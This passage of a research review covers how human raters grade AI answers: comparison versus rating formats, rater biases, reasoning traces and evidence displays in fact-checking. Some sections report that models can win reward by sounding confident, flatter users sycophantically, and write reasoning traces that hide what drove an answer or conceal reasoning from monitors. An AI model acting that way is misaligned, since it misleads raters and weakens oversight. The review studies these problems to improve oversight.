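The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because Hsee found that people also give more weight to hard-to-judge differences when they compare options side by side. Comparison should help raters notice when one answer covers far more than the other, as Marsh expected with the lectures. When the answers match on substance, or the rater can't check the substance, tone may be the clearest difference. Tripathi and colleagues say their judges' bias is consistent with one that Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo observed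 in people in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. To find out whether side-by-side grading makes that human bias worse, people would need to grade the same rewritten answers in both formats.

Even a modest bias would matter in training. Suppose raters compare equally accurate answers and pick the more confident one 60% of the time. Under the formula in the first section, the reward model fits those choices by scoring the more confident answer ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The language model can then raise its score by sounding more confident without being more accurate.

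### The case for comparison

People use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a study of aesthetic judgments in which one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. A simple model of a rating shows why this causes trouble:

score = quality of the answer + leniency of the rater + random error

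If those two annotators differ only in leniency, an answer that is one point better than its rival will score 0.35 points lower when the strict annotator grades it and the lenient one grades the rival. In a side-by-side comparison, one person judges both answers, so her leniency cancels out. Developers can also subtract each rater's average from her scores, but that requires many scores per rater and won't correct for someone who becomes stricter during the day.

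Annotators in the same study agreed more when they compared than when they rated. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The ranges overlap, so the advantage is modest. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for eight people who judged how well captions fitted images. They worked faster and agreed more when they compared than when they gave direct ratings, even after the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons.

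Both studies involve images, and agreement between raters is different from accuracy. Eight people may agree on a caption because they all noticed it was better, or because they all liked the same irrelevant flourish. This difference hardly matters for questions of taste, where the developer wants to know what people prefer. But on the lease question, raters could all agree on the wrong notice period.

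Comparison also helps raters notice small differences. A rater might give two good summaries a 6 each but see, when reading them side by side, that one leaves out a detail. In the Bansal study, 41% of pairs tied when raters scored each output separately, and 31% tied when they compared the outputs directly. Some of the extra preferences from direct comparison will have reflected real differences and others only noise, but the study had no independent measure of quality to separate them.

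Showing answers side by side might also help raters notice sycophancy, because an answer that merely agrees with the tenant is easier to spot next to one that corrects him. If both answers flatter him, the rater has no correction to compare them with. "Studies of whether people notice sycophancy" covers a related design, which compares a model's replies to users with opposite views.

### More than two answers

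A developer could show the rater three or more answers at once, such as one month, two months and three months. She could tell from the disagreement that at least two are wrong, but she would still need the lease to find out which.

Adding options can also change the choice between the original two. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers, then replaced one and asked again. The order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. This experiment also used judge models, and it measured consistency, not whether the extra answer helped them find the right one. A ranking of three answers may therefore depend on which weak answer happened to be the third. Asking the rater which answers are right, instead of which is best, would make use of the disagreement and avoid part of this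 problem.

### Order, length and the model's name

A human rater or judge model may prefer an answer because of its position. GPT-4o-mini, one of Yagubyan's judges, mostly preferred the answer labelled A in 21 of the 29 pairs. The cause is uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A and may have favoured its own style. Developers can guard against order effects in people by showing each order to half the raters. With judge models, they can run both orders and treat a changed choice as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did. Both methods prevent position from favouring one model overall, but they don't make individual choices more careful.

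Length is a less consistent influence. In the Bansal study, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and separate scores didn't rise with length either. But Alpaca's answers were short and had a length limit, so raters never had to compare a paragraph with a page-long answer. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately made answers more elaborate, and their judges switched to the elaborate version about as often as to the assertive one. The two findings are compatible, since raters may ignore ordinary variation in length but still reward padding that sounds expert.

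Knowing which model wrote an answer could also affect its grade. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page first introduced the model, describing the true model to a third of the participants, a stronger one to another third and a weaker one to the rest. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message and invent humorous acronyms.

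Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described. Changes in people's opinions tracked whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, but had no clear relation to the quality of their work.

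The description also affected how people worked. On the acronym task, those who expected a stronger model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as those who expected a weaker one. They may have accepted its suggestions more readily, though they also sent more messages and seemed to be searching for something better.

Participants in this study gave their overall impression of a model after using it rather than grading single answers labeled with its name, so the size of the effect on ordinary grading is unknown. But hiding the name takes almost no effort, and raters don't need it to judge whether an answer is right. Arena already hides names, although raters can still recognize a model by its distinctive style.

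### Ties

Letting raters call a tie keeps them from inventing a preference, but they can also overuse it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators called ties between 0% and 26% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. According to the paper, this suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

A tie can also hide whether the rater thinks the answers are good or bad. The screen in the Bansal study had one button for "Equally Good/Bad". A rater would press it for two correct answers about the lease or for two wrong ones, and the usual training method discards the record in either case. Separate buttons for "both acceptable" and "both wrong" would record which it was, and the developer needs that information.

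Two answers to an open-ended request may be equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes 31,250 human grades of answers to such requests, including both separate scores and comparisons. Twenty-five people scored each of 750 answers. With that many scores, a developer can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike, although both may average 3 out of 5.

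### Asking about one quality at a time

An overall preference depends on both what a rater notices and how much she cares about it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having 21 judge models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and also choose which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. In one pair about home workouts, 8 of 19 judges preferred the first plan and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful, but they gave these qualities different weight when choosing a winner. The 85.9% excludes judgments that changed when the answers swapped places, which probably raises the figure.

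A small human study by Cao and colleagues had a similar result. Seven people judged 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of judgments of individual qualities. Because the pairs were few and hand-picked, the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

Agreement was much lower on some of the most important qualities. When two judge models chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy 64.2% of the time and about the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time. Asking graders about accuracy separately doesn't give them a way to check it.

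Separate questions do let the developer decide how much each quality should count. Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice with a weighted sum:

support for A = starting bias + sum of (weight of each quality × which answer has more of it)

Suppose response A is more confident, response B is more accurate, and a rater's choices imply a weight of 1.2 for confidence and 1.0 for accuracy. With no starting bias, A wins by 0.2. If the developer sets the confidence weight to zero, B wins by 1.0, and nobody has to grade the pair again. A model could still gain by making its errors look accurate, but it would gain nothing directly from a confident tone.

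Cao and colleagues learned new weights from existing labels instead of setting them by hand. On pairs they hadn't used for fitting, this raised the judges' average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and agreement rose for all 21 judges. The labels came from people, AI systems and benchmarks, so closer agreement doesn't always mean more accurate judgment. If the people who labelled the pairs liked confident answers, the new weights would favour confidence too. The method also takes many more questions, and no human rater could answer 87 of them per pair, so a developer would have to pick a few, such as questions about accuracy, completeness and tone.

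### When to use each format

Separate ratings suit questions with a standard that doesn't depend on the other answer, such as whether a claim matches its source, code meets a specification, or advice is safe. They let raters record that every answer is wrong, which a forced choice doesn't. Tripathi's results also support using them when answers differ in tone and the criterion is strict, although this has been tested only with judge models. Raters need examples of what each score means. With only a number, they are like the students who didn't know whether ten programs was a lot. Several people should score any answer whose grade matters.

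Side-by-side comparisons work well for judging matters of taste and for choosing among answers that have already passed an accuracy check. Given two polite, correct replies to a complaint, raters can more easily give consistent answers to "Which would you rather receive?" than to "How good is this out of 7?" The screen should hide the models' names, vary the order of the replies and allow a tie. It makes sense to repeat close comparisons with other raters before treating the winner as better.

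Many tasks need both single ratings and side-by-side choices. A rater could first check each answer about the lease against the document, without seeing the other answer, and then compare only those that passed. The search-answer platform described in the first section uses a similar sequence. A rater who compares first may let her preference for the more confident answer affect her accuracy scores.

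A final evaluation should include a rating format that the developer didn't use in training. If a model trained on comparisons wins comparisons but scores only slightly higher when its answers are rated separately, as in the Bansal study, the developer should find out why before concluding that the model has improved. People who will read one answer at a time should also grade some answers that way, preferably after trying to use them.

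## Experiments that show raters the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace appears to show the rater how the model arrived at its answer, which a second answer for comparison does not. Many models now write a trace before they answer, so developers often have one to show. Several experiments from 2026 tested how seeing the trace affects people's judgment.

### Problems the raters could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem, so they had to rely mostly on the model's own account. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that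 reveals its full reasoning trace. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The first group saw only the question and R1's answer. The second also saw the full trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, written by a second model in under 250 words. The last two groups saw explanations that a separate model wrote afterwards from the question and the answer. One group got a one-sided argument that the answer was right, and the other got a two-sided explanation of why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

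| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so no display made people good at this task. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The one-sided explanation comes closest to that description. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by about 14.

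The trace doesn't fit the description well. Acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones didn't rise. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, grew from 6 points with the answer alone to 21 with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. The paper calls the two-sided explanation the only display that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but by its own figures the summary also led people to do both, by smaller margins. A fairer criticism of the trace is that it didn't help people catch errors, since they accepted just over half of the wrong answers with or without it.

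All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate rests on only 96 or 100 judgments. Raters accepted wrong answers in 54 of 100 judgments with the trace and 45 of 96 with the two-sided explanation. The paper's main statistical tests compare each display only with the two-sided explanation. Accuracy showed no significant difference between the two-sided explanation and the trace (p = 0.93), but it was lower with the answer alone (p = 0.03). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the displays worked equally well. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0, so there may be no advantage. For wrong answers, the only clear result is that the odds of acceptance were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one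 (p = 0.017).

None of these tests compares showing the trace with showing the answer alone, so they can't test the claim about persuasion. Accuracy was 7 points higher with the trace, but a rough calculation from the published rates gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether traces inform people or only persuade them.

The trace and the two-sided explanation tied on accuracy partly because half of the answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way when 20% of the answers were wrong, they would judge 69% of answers correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided explanation. With 80% wrong, the figures would be 52% and 56%. A developer who sends raters mostly doubtful answers therefore has more reason to show both sides.

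Participants' ratings of the traces offer a clue to how a trace could help people who can't check it. After each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They accepted 87% of the answers when they said yes and 36% when they said no. The published rates imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong in the first group and about 56% in the second. A confusing trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer, but people treated it as a strong one. Training could easily remove this sign if it rewarded the model for traces that read well.

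The two-sided explanations may also have worked without anyone confirming a specific error. In the paper's example, a calculus problem that R1 solved correctly, the case against the answer lists possible slips, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half, without showing that R1 made any of them. This reminds the reader that the answer could be wrong, but gives her less to check than an objection that cites clause 11 of a lease. But people with two-sided explanations also accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, so general suspicion can't explain the whole pattern.

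Before seeing R1's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who claimed to know it gave their own answer first. The table shows how accurately participants judged R1's answers.

| Display | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
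| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Showing only the answer gave the best result for people who knew the solution and the worst for everyone else. This makes sense because someone with her own answer only has to compare it with the model's, and reading more argument can lead her to change a correct verdict. But the first column probably rests on few judgments. The paper gives no counts for it, and 8 correct verdicts out of 13 would produce its 61.5%. It would be a mistake to choose a display for experts based on this result.

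### Solving problems with the model's help

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which people had to produce answers themselves. Each of the 559 participants worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with a chatbot beside the questions. The problems needed no specialist knowledge, so a patient reader could check the chatbot's reasoning. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, including that any display of reasoning would raise scores. The chatbot answered five of the ten problems correctly.

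| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average length of the session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

The answer-only and summary groups are the easiest to compare fairly, because both used GPT-5 and both saw its answer without an extra step. Summaries raised trust but not performance. This is stronger evidence than most null results because, given the published spread of scores, any average benefit from the summaries was probably smaller than a quarter of a problem out of ten.

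Unlike the other group, people who saw summaries also had to rate the reasoning after every problem, which probably explains some of the extra 16 minutes. If those questions made them think harder about the reasoning, their scores should have improved, but they didn't.

The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for that group. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models may still differ in writing style and in how convincing their mistakes look. The full-trace group also read the reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer. The drop of 0.72 problems could come from the traces' length, the model's style, the button or some combination.

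Participants' descriptions give some support to length as an explanation. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces too long or confusing, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". About 35% of the full-trace group said they had mainly taken their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28% of the summary group. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 5, so the full-trace average of 5.46 could reflect more copying. It could also reflect confusion on problems where the chatbot was right. The researchers report only total scores, not separate scores for problems the chatbot got right and wrong, so readers can't tell over-reliance from under-reliance.

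In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanation was harder to follow. This suggests that a long trace that few people read closely should do badly. Fernandes and colleagues see a conflict with those experiments because they take them to predict that explanations requiring more effort will reduce over-reliance, but that reading seems mistaken.

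Seeing the reasoning also didn't help people recognise their own mistakes. Every group overestimated its score, by 1.7 to 2.4 problems. On a 100-point scale, people were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap didn't differ reliably between the groups. If a developer gives more weight to grades that raters say they are sure of, showing traces probably won't make those confidence reports more informative.

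### Finding a planted error

Most raters who read traces need to know whether a particular step is wrong, and the layout of the reasoning may affect how easily they can tell. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts on 50 people recruited from university classes. The researchers had GPT-5 solve school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions about supplied passages in every layout, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. A typical solution had about four steps.

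The researchers then planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each participant saw one problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, and either marked the faulty step, reported no error or said they couldn't tell. At the end, participants chose the most helpful layout overall, though five saw no difference.

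| Layout | Noticed an error | Marked the right step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A solution built on a template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
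| A direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

With plain text, people located the error correctly 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms 7.7% of the time. With the layout that got the most votes, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. The difference in false alarms is three judgments and could easily be chance, but the difference in location is much harder to dismiss. The location percentages leave out cases where people sensed an error but didn't pick a step, so it is fairer to count every faulty solution. By that count, people found the right step in 21 of 24 plain solutions (88%) and 12 of 24 planned ones (50%).

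People noticed that something was wrong in at least nine out of ten faulty solutions, whatever the layout, so layout mattered mainly for locating the fault. A plan may make the fault harder to locate because it describes a step that the solution later carries out, which gives the reader two plausible places to mark. Layout may matter little if raters only accept or reject an answer, but it matters more when they mark individual steps for use in training.

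Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred layouts that served them worse. The votes support this only modestly. The planned layout received 13 votes, while plain text and the series of smaller questions received 11 each, and people located errors in the smaller questions almost as well as in plain text. Still, such votes alone are not a sound basis for choosing a layout. When participants said which layout made errors easiest to locate, 13 named the smaller questions, 10 named plain text and 5 named the planned layout. They correctly ranked the planned layout well behind the other two, but put the smaller questions ahead of plain text, where people had actually done slightly better.

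An ordinary rater would probably miss more errors than these participants did. The participants saw the same problem six times, so a number that appeared in only one solution would stand out. The layouts came in random order, which kept this repetition from favouring any one of them, but it could have raised detection in all six. The experiment also had no group that judged answers without seeing any reasoning, so its results can guide the choice between kinds of reasoning but can't show that raters do better with reasoning than with the answer alone.

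### Why the results differ

Lim's participants noticed more than nine in ten of the planted errors, while Palod's participants who saw R1's traces rejected only 46 of 100 wrong answers. The most likely reason is that Lim's participants could check the steps by redoing a sum or looking back at the passage, whereas few of Palod's could verify a calculation from university-entrance physics. This matches the earlier prediction that a trace should help when a wrong step is easier to spot than a wrong answer. For the tenant's question, the trace's usefulness would depend on whether the rater also has the lease.

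Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. Lim and colleagues altered correct solutions, so the error could clash with the problem or with the steps around it. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps usually build on it, and the model may give a reason for it. Some natural errors are omissions, like the missing clause 11, and a rater could approve every line of the trace without noticing them. Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of error, and neither was an omission.

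The tasks differed too. Fernandes's participants had to choose an answer, so their scores depend on their own skill at logic as well as on their use of the chatbot. A participant could see that the chatbot's reasoning was flawed and then pick another wrong option. Fernandes's finding about summaries is therefore firm for people solving problems but less certain for raters, who only have to accept or reject an answer. Palod and colleagues measured decisions to accept or reject directly, but with 25 people per display.

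Researchers could separate these explanations by having people grade natural errors with and without the means to check them, keeping the model and timing the same for every display. Present evidence best supports showing reasoning when a task has short steps, the layout is plain and the rater can consult source material.

### Confident wording and the timing of the reasoning

Raters also respond to how confident the reasoning sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Every answer came with reasoning, which was sound in half the cases and flawed in the rest. The reasoning ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither.

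People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, 84% when it ended with a hesitant one and 91% when it had neither. They accepted 94% when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. The 12-point gap between confident and hesitant endings was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning. The researchers assigned the endings without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the endings gave participants no information about its quality.

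Not every rejection in this experiment should count as good judgment. In the paper's example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the correct answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast. A person who rejected that answer because of the mistake would be right about the reasoning but wrong about the answer. Raters need separate questions about the reasoning and the answer, and a developer who wants an accuracy grade should say which one it covers.

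Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some people saw it at once, some after a short delay, and others only if they clicked a button. They found no significant difference between the groups, but with 22 or 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The result also doesn't settle whether the button in Fernandes's experiment mattered, because that button held back the answer, not the reasoning.

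The finding about wording is easier to act on. Developers could remove sentences such as "I am confident in my reasoning" from a trace before raters see it, unless they have evidence that the model is more accurate when it expresses more certainty.

### Traces and tools designed for checking

Most traces in these experiments came from methods designed to improve a model's answers, with little thought for human readers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompts the model to write steps that a person can check one at a time. Each step includes its goal, premises and partial result. The reader can click on a premise to highlight the earlier steps it came from. If she finds a mistake, she can comment on that step, and the model continues from there while keeping the earlier work.

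On mathematical problems, models did as well with this format as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and users found it more useful and easier to use. Those impressions are encouraging, but Lim's participants also liked the planned layout and still marked the wrong step in it 9 times out of 21. A test with planted and natural errors would show whether self-contained steps help people find errors or only feel easier to read.

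Long traces are harder to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one. The users described such traces as long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises, especially where the model had changed course. Some searched the web to check individual claims. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that automates part of this work.

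ReasonDiag splits a model's reasoning trace into sentences, identifies those that make checkable claims, and maps which claims depend on which. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether a step follows from its premises. In one example, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from that premise, but the telescope launched in 1990. A fact check can flag the date, and the map then shows which later steps depend on it.

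Interviews with 16 people indicated that the tool helped them understand traces and find faulty steps and their causes. Like Schröppel's user ratings, this is weaker evidence than a count of errors found and missed. The tool also flags a claim when web sources conflict or when it finds no sources, because the researchers preferred extra warnings to missed errors. Users have to decide which warnings are sound, so they are grading an AI's criticism as well as an AI's answer. The section "Oversight experiments with critiques, debates and two-sided arguments" covers how well people do that.

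### What a trace leaves out

ReasonDiag and human readers can examine only what the trace contains. The trace may also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't show what actually produced the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always the first. The models then leaned toward the first option on new questions, but justified it on other grounds in their written explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar result for models that write long reasoning traces, including R1. When a hint in the question changed a model's answer, the trace usually didn't mention the hint.

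This matters most for noticing sycophancy. The tenant's message also contains a hint, because he says he expects to give one month's notice. A model could settle on one month because he expects it, then write a trace that cites only clause 4. A rater who searched the trace for signs of flattery would find an ordinary legal argument. She could still tell from the lease that the answer is wrong, but not from the trace that the model would have given a different answer to a tenant who expected something else.

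Summaries remove more. According to Palod and colleagues, users of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic see what appear to be summaries instead of full traces. In the calculus example, R1's trace includes a rule about symmetrical integrals, a doubt about whether the rule is always valid and a second derivation of it. The summary includes only the rule and the result. This did no harm because R1 was right, but on a problem where the model's doubts were justified, omitting them would remove a useful warning. Whoever writes the summary, whether a person or a model, therefore needs instructions to keep doubts, changes of direction and steps the model didn't verify.

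Even a complete trace may record less of the work as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. Developers pursue those improvements to make models more capable, so they can't expect to avoid the effect just by changing how raters grade.

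The experiments in this section all used models from 2025 or earlier, or text that researchers had prepared. A newer model's trace might be shorter and easier to read, with fewer visible mistakes, because it leaves out more of the model's work. A rater could reasonably use such a trace to find claims to check against the lease, but she shouldn't raise the grade just because the trace shows no sign of guessing, flattery or doubt.

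## Experiments that show confidence, verdicts and evidence

A reasoning trace can help a rater find claims worth checking, but she still has to check them. A developer could instead show her evidence, such as quotations from web pages, without the model's reasoning or conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this display with several others, and their experiments are the closest test yet of what paid raters should see.

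### Fact-checking with parts of an AI's report

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies, and didn't select them for skill at fact-checking. Raters saw the user's question, the whole answer and the sentence to judge, and decided whether that sentence was accurate. They could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

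Most groups also had help from an AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains how the evidence bears on each claim and ends with a verdict. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in the search results.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left an average of 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict as its confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", the answer would be "accurate" and the score 61%. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

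The main comparison covers the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, so these are the cases a developer would most want people to judge. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences, and each group had a different display. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's report, from the search results alone up to the full report with its confidence score. The last group saw a simple debate made up of two full reports without scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

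| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

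The paper doesn't print the 45% figure, but it follows from the other two numbers in its row. The paper gives two values for the unassisted baseline, 69.3% in a caption and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower value fits the split figures better, since 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 is about 67.4.

Evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error at six or seven points when the AI was wrong, so a small harm is still possible. The overall gain of 6 points is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline. Even if no display made any difference, at least one of the nine comparisons would have a p-value that low about one time in five.

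The harm from combining verdicts with reasoning is much better established (p < 0.001). Raters who saw both did very well when the AI was right but worse than chance when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this, even though every score in this comparison was 62% or lower.

A verdict and a score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance (p = 0.042). The researchers found no significant harm from the verdict alone or from the displays without a verdict. However, the estimated drop for one of those displays was almost as large as for the verdict and score, so the experiment doesn't show that the verdict alone is safe.

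The debate display avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also built the debate by pairing one report from the runs that ended in "accurate" with one from the runs that ended in "inaccurate", rather than training the AI to argue for both sides. "Oversight experiments with critiques, debates and two-sided arguments" covers purpose-built debates with several turns.

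Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Verdicts with reasoning still caused over-reliance, whereas a higher bonus reduced it in the maze experiments. With the bonus, raters shown evidence scored 72.4% and unassisted raters scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence-only display still depended on the AI's choices, because its quotations came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the run that selected the quotations had also reached the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may often have been useful anyway. Raters could also search the web for other evidence, unlike a rater who has only a chosen extract from the lease.

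### Whether people use the sources

Many chatbots put links next to an answer and leave the reader to open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

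| Shown with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

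Accuracy in the last column is low partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. All participants saw Theta's answer, so the experiment didn't include an evidence-only display like the one at DeepMind.

The researchers found that the links to sources were real and relevant, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of questions right, while those who had sources but didn't open any got 24.2%. People who opened sources may have been more careful already, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of reading them. Sources also made people more confident in their answers even when Theta was wrong, which is a reason not to treat raters' confidence as a sign that they checked.

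Sometimes the explanation contained evidence against the answer. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which means about half the continent's people live in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Still, a tool that highlights contradictions would give raters something specific to check.

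In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict and certainty score. Each of the 208 participants considered eight claims from fact-checking websites and chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

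Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. These results don't show how much the documents improved people's judgment, because every group could open them.

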